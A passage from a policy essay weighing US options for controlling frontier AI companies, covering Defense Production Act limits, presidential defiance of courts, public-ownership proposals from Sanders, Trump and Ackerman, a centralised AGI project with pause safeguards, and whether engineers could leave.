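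This is a fairly mild way to gather information, similar to Biden's reporting order, but it is less clear how it would stop anything. The New Republic also proposes giving the directors "some say" in keeping projects consistent with national security, but directors without a vote cannot halt a training run.

The legal argument is weaker. The New Republic distinguishes its plan from Truman's steel seizure by arguing that steel posed no threat to the state. But a graver threat would not give a president the authorisation from Congress that Truman lacked. Declaring an emergency would not provide it either, because the National Emergencies Act only lets a president use powers that other statutes already contain. The information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act might support the demand for documents, but the Act does not expressly let the president appoint company directors. The New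 Republic also claims that the president may use the Act to conscript any product with a military application, which sounds like the lapsed requisition power.

The New Republic suggests that in a true emergency the president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling against him, as Abraham Lincoln defied Chief Justice Roger Taney in 1861, but the history gives this little support. With a rebellion under way and Congress not in session, Lincoln had let the army suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, between Philadelphia and Washington. Soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland man, and Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend the right. Taney was acting alone, not for the Supreme Court, and he had addressed his writ to the general holding Merryman, not to Lincoln.

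The Constitution expressly allows habeas corpus to be suspended during a rebellion, though it does not say who may order it. Lincoln asked whether he would break his oath by letting the government fall in order to keep a single law, but he also told Congress that he did not believe he had broken any law. Congress authorised suspension in 1863. Lincoln was disputing one judge's reading of an unclear clause in the middle of a civil war. Defying a judgment of the whole Supreme Court over a disputed forecast would be a much larger step. Truman returned the steel mills after he lost in the Supreme Court, even though the country was fighting a war in Korea.

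Many people would forgive a president who broke the law to stop a machine that was about to kill millions. Breaking the law to install new directors is harder to justify, because they would need months to read the files and write their reports, and the government could ask Congress in that time.

### Public ownership and its different aims

Owning a company would give the government more control than a silent seat on its board. In 2026, politicians and writers with little else in common proposed some form of public ownership, though for different reasons.

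Senator Bernie Sanders mainly wants the public to share the gains and the control. His essay *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* argues that AI models learned from books, songs, code and research that millions of people made, so the public should own a share of the result. His bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. A seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party, would vote the shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* quotes him as saying that Americans must be able to "slow it down".

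The two aims conflict. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, which on the senator's estimate of $7 trillion comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If the commission halted the most advanced work and the companies lost half their value, the payment would fall to about $500, so voters would have a financial reason to oppose a halt. Senator Angus King called this a "built-in conflict of interest" (quoted in Chalfant 2026, *Debatable*). Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects from the left that AI is designed to cheapen labour and that nationalising it would not change this. A public owner could in principle choose a different purpose for AI, but it would have less reason to if it depended on the dividends.

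Reason (2026) argues that taking half the stock would violate the constitutional guarantee of compensation when the government takes property. Bernie Sanders calls it a tax, and governments do not compensate people for taxes. Still, a tax that transfers half the ownership of a few companies looks much like a seizure. Roll Call (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump could still veto the bill.

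Trump wants the government to own stakes in AI companies without slowing them down. In June he described a possible "partnership with the American public" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground*). When TIME later asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" and pointed to the government's purchase of 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Intel deal gave the government no seat on the board, so a similar stake in an AI company would not let it stop anything. OpenAI was reportedly willing to consider giving the government 5 per cent (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*).

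These stakes are formally voluntary, but CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before the executive agreed to the deal.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take AI companies away from their owners. In his column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". When readers took his proposal for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners "should get nothing". He regards the matter as a "sovereignty question" and the DPA as the means of taking the companies.

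The principle is attractive, since no country would let a private citizen own a nuclear warhead. But he also suspects that the industry's warnings may be a fraud to keep share prices up. If they are, the companies do not hold a weapon of mass destruction, and he loses his main reason for taking them without payment. The nuclear comparison also supports a narrower policy, in which a government could own only the most dangerous models. Even under the state monopoly on fissile material after 1946, private firms could work with the material under contract.

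His legal route is doubtful too. A year earlier, in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (Forever Wars), he had conceded that outright nationalisation might be impossible under the DPA. He suggested setting contract prices just short of confiscation, and adding judges to the Supreme Court if it stood by *Youngstown*. But if a president added judges to get one seizure approved, the court would be a weak check on seizures by the next president.

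| Proposal | Main aim | What the state would get | Could it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | Share wealth and control | Half the stock, with votes | Probably, at a cost to the dividend |
| Trump | Share the gains and stay ahead of China | A minority stake | Not on the Intel terms |
| Spencer Ackerman | Take a dangerous weapon from private owners | The whole company | Yes |

### Who would control the state's AI

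Critics of all three plans fear what officials would do with the technology. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that a government owning AI could "rewrite history", put Americans under mass surveillance and make benefits depend on approved behaviour (Fortune, 2026). As a technology investor he has an interest in the outcome, but the danger is real and makes private companies more valuable as a check on the state. The Sanders bill offers some protection by requiring Senate approval for its seven commissioners, more than there is for a stake the president negotiates himself. CBS News reports that Trump has acquired the government's existing stakes without approval from Congress. It also reports that he holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of shares in Nvidia, a company in which he has considered having the government take a stake.

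It is also uncertain whether the government could manage such companies well. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* quotes Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that Washington has many dealmakers but "no chief investment officer". Even Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side in its dispute with Anthropic, said in September that he hoped the government would not take ownership stakes in AI companies, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

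The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders are more hopeful. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), they cite the successes of American national laboratories, and public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. They would nationalise the companies only if investors abandoned them. This would avoid most of the compulsion, because an owner facing bankruptcy has little left to lose.

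### A central project or a partnership

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. The Commission feared a rival's use of the technology. A central project might also help address fears of the technology itself, because a single laboratory would not have to race domestic competitors and would be easier to guard against theft.

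Barnett and Scher weigh these advantages and still think a national project would be unacceptably dangerous. They rate its risk of misuse by terrorists and criminals as low, but its risks of war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule as high. For an international halt, they rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium and the other three as low. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who already favour a halt. They concede that a national project would make a later halt at home simpler, since the government would have fewer developers to coordinate.

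Whether a government AI project would stop dangerous work depends on how the government designed it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to have such a project, but proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or block the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and anyone with a safety concern could raise it anonymously through a representative. These rules would give engineers in a state laboratory more power to stop dangerous work than most employees have, but they would be hard to keep if the president had founded the project to win a race.

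Belfield prefers a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, which he expects to be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a project run by one state or one company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called close partnership with governments "super important", in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But partnership is not always voluntary, because Belfield's main incentive for joining is access to advanced chips, and a company that cannot get them cannot train a leading model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might achieve the same result under the DPA by taking so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could compete. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

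### Engineers can still leave

Nationalising a company gives the state its computers, contracts and models, but not its staff. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want to cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and say that anyone dissatisfied "can go elsewhere". They observe that leading models lose their value within months, as newer ones appear. If the best researchers left, the government would soon own an outdated model.

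Some of the ownership plans would make resignations more likely, because many AI engineers are paid partly in shares. Spencer Ackerman's proposed confiscation would take all of these shares, and the Sanders tax, which takes stock from every holder in proportion, would halve the engineers' claim on the company. A government that wanted to win a race would have to make up the loss or persuade the staff that the work mattered, while one that wanted a halt might welcome the resignations unless the engineers went to a laboratory abroad.

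The freedom to resign is worth much less to an engineer who has nowhere else to work. If the government took over the leading laboratories and banned everyone else from training advanced models, an engineer who resigned could not practise her profession anywhere else in the country. Her position would be close to that of the gold miners in 1942.
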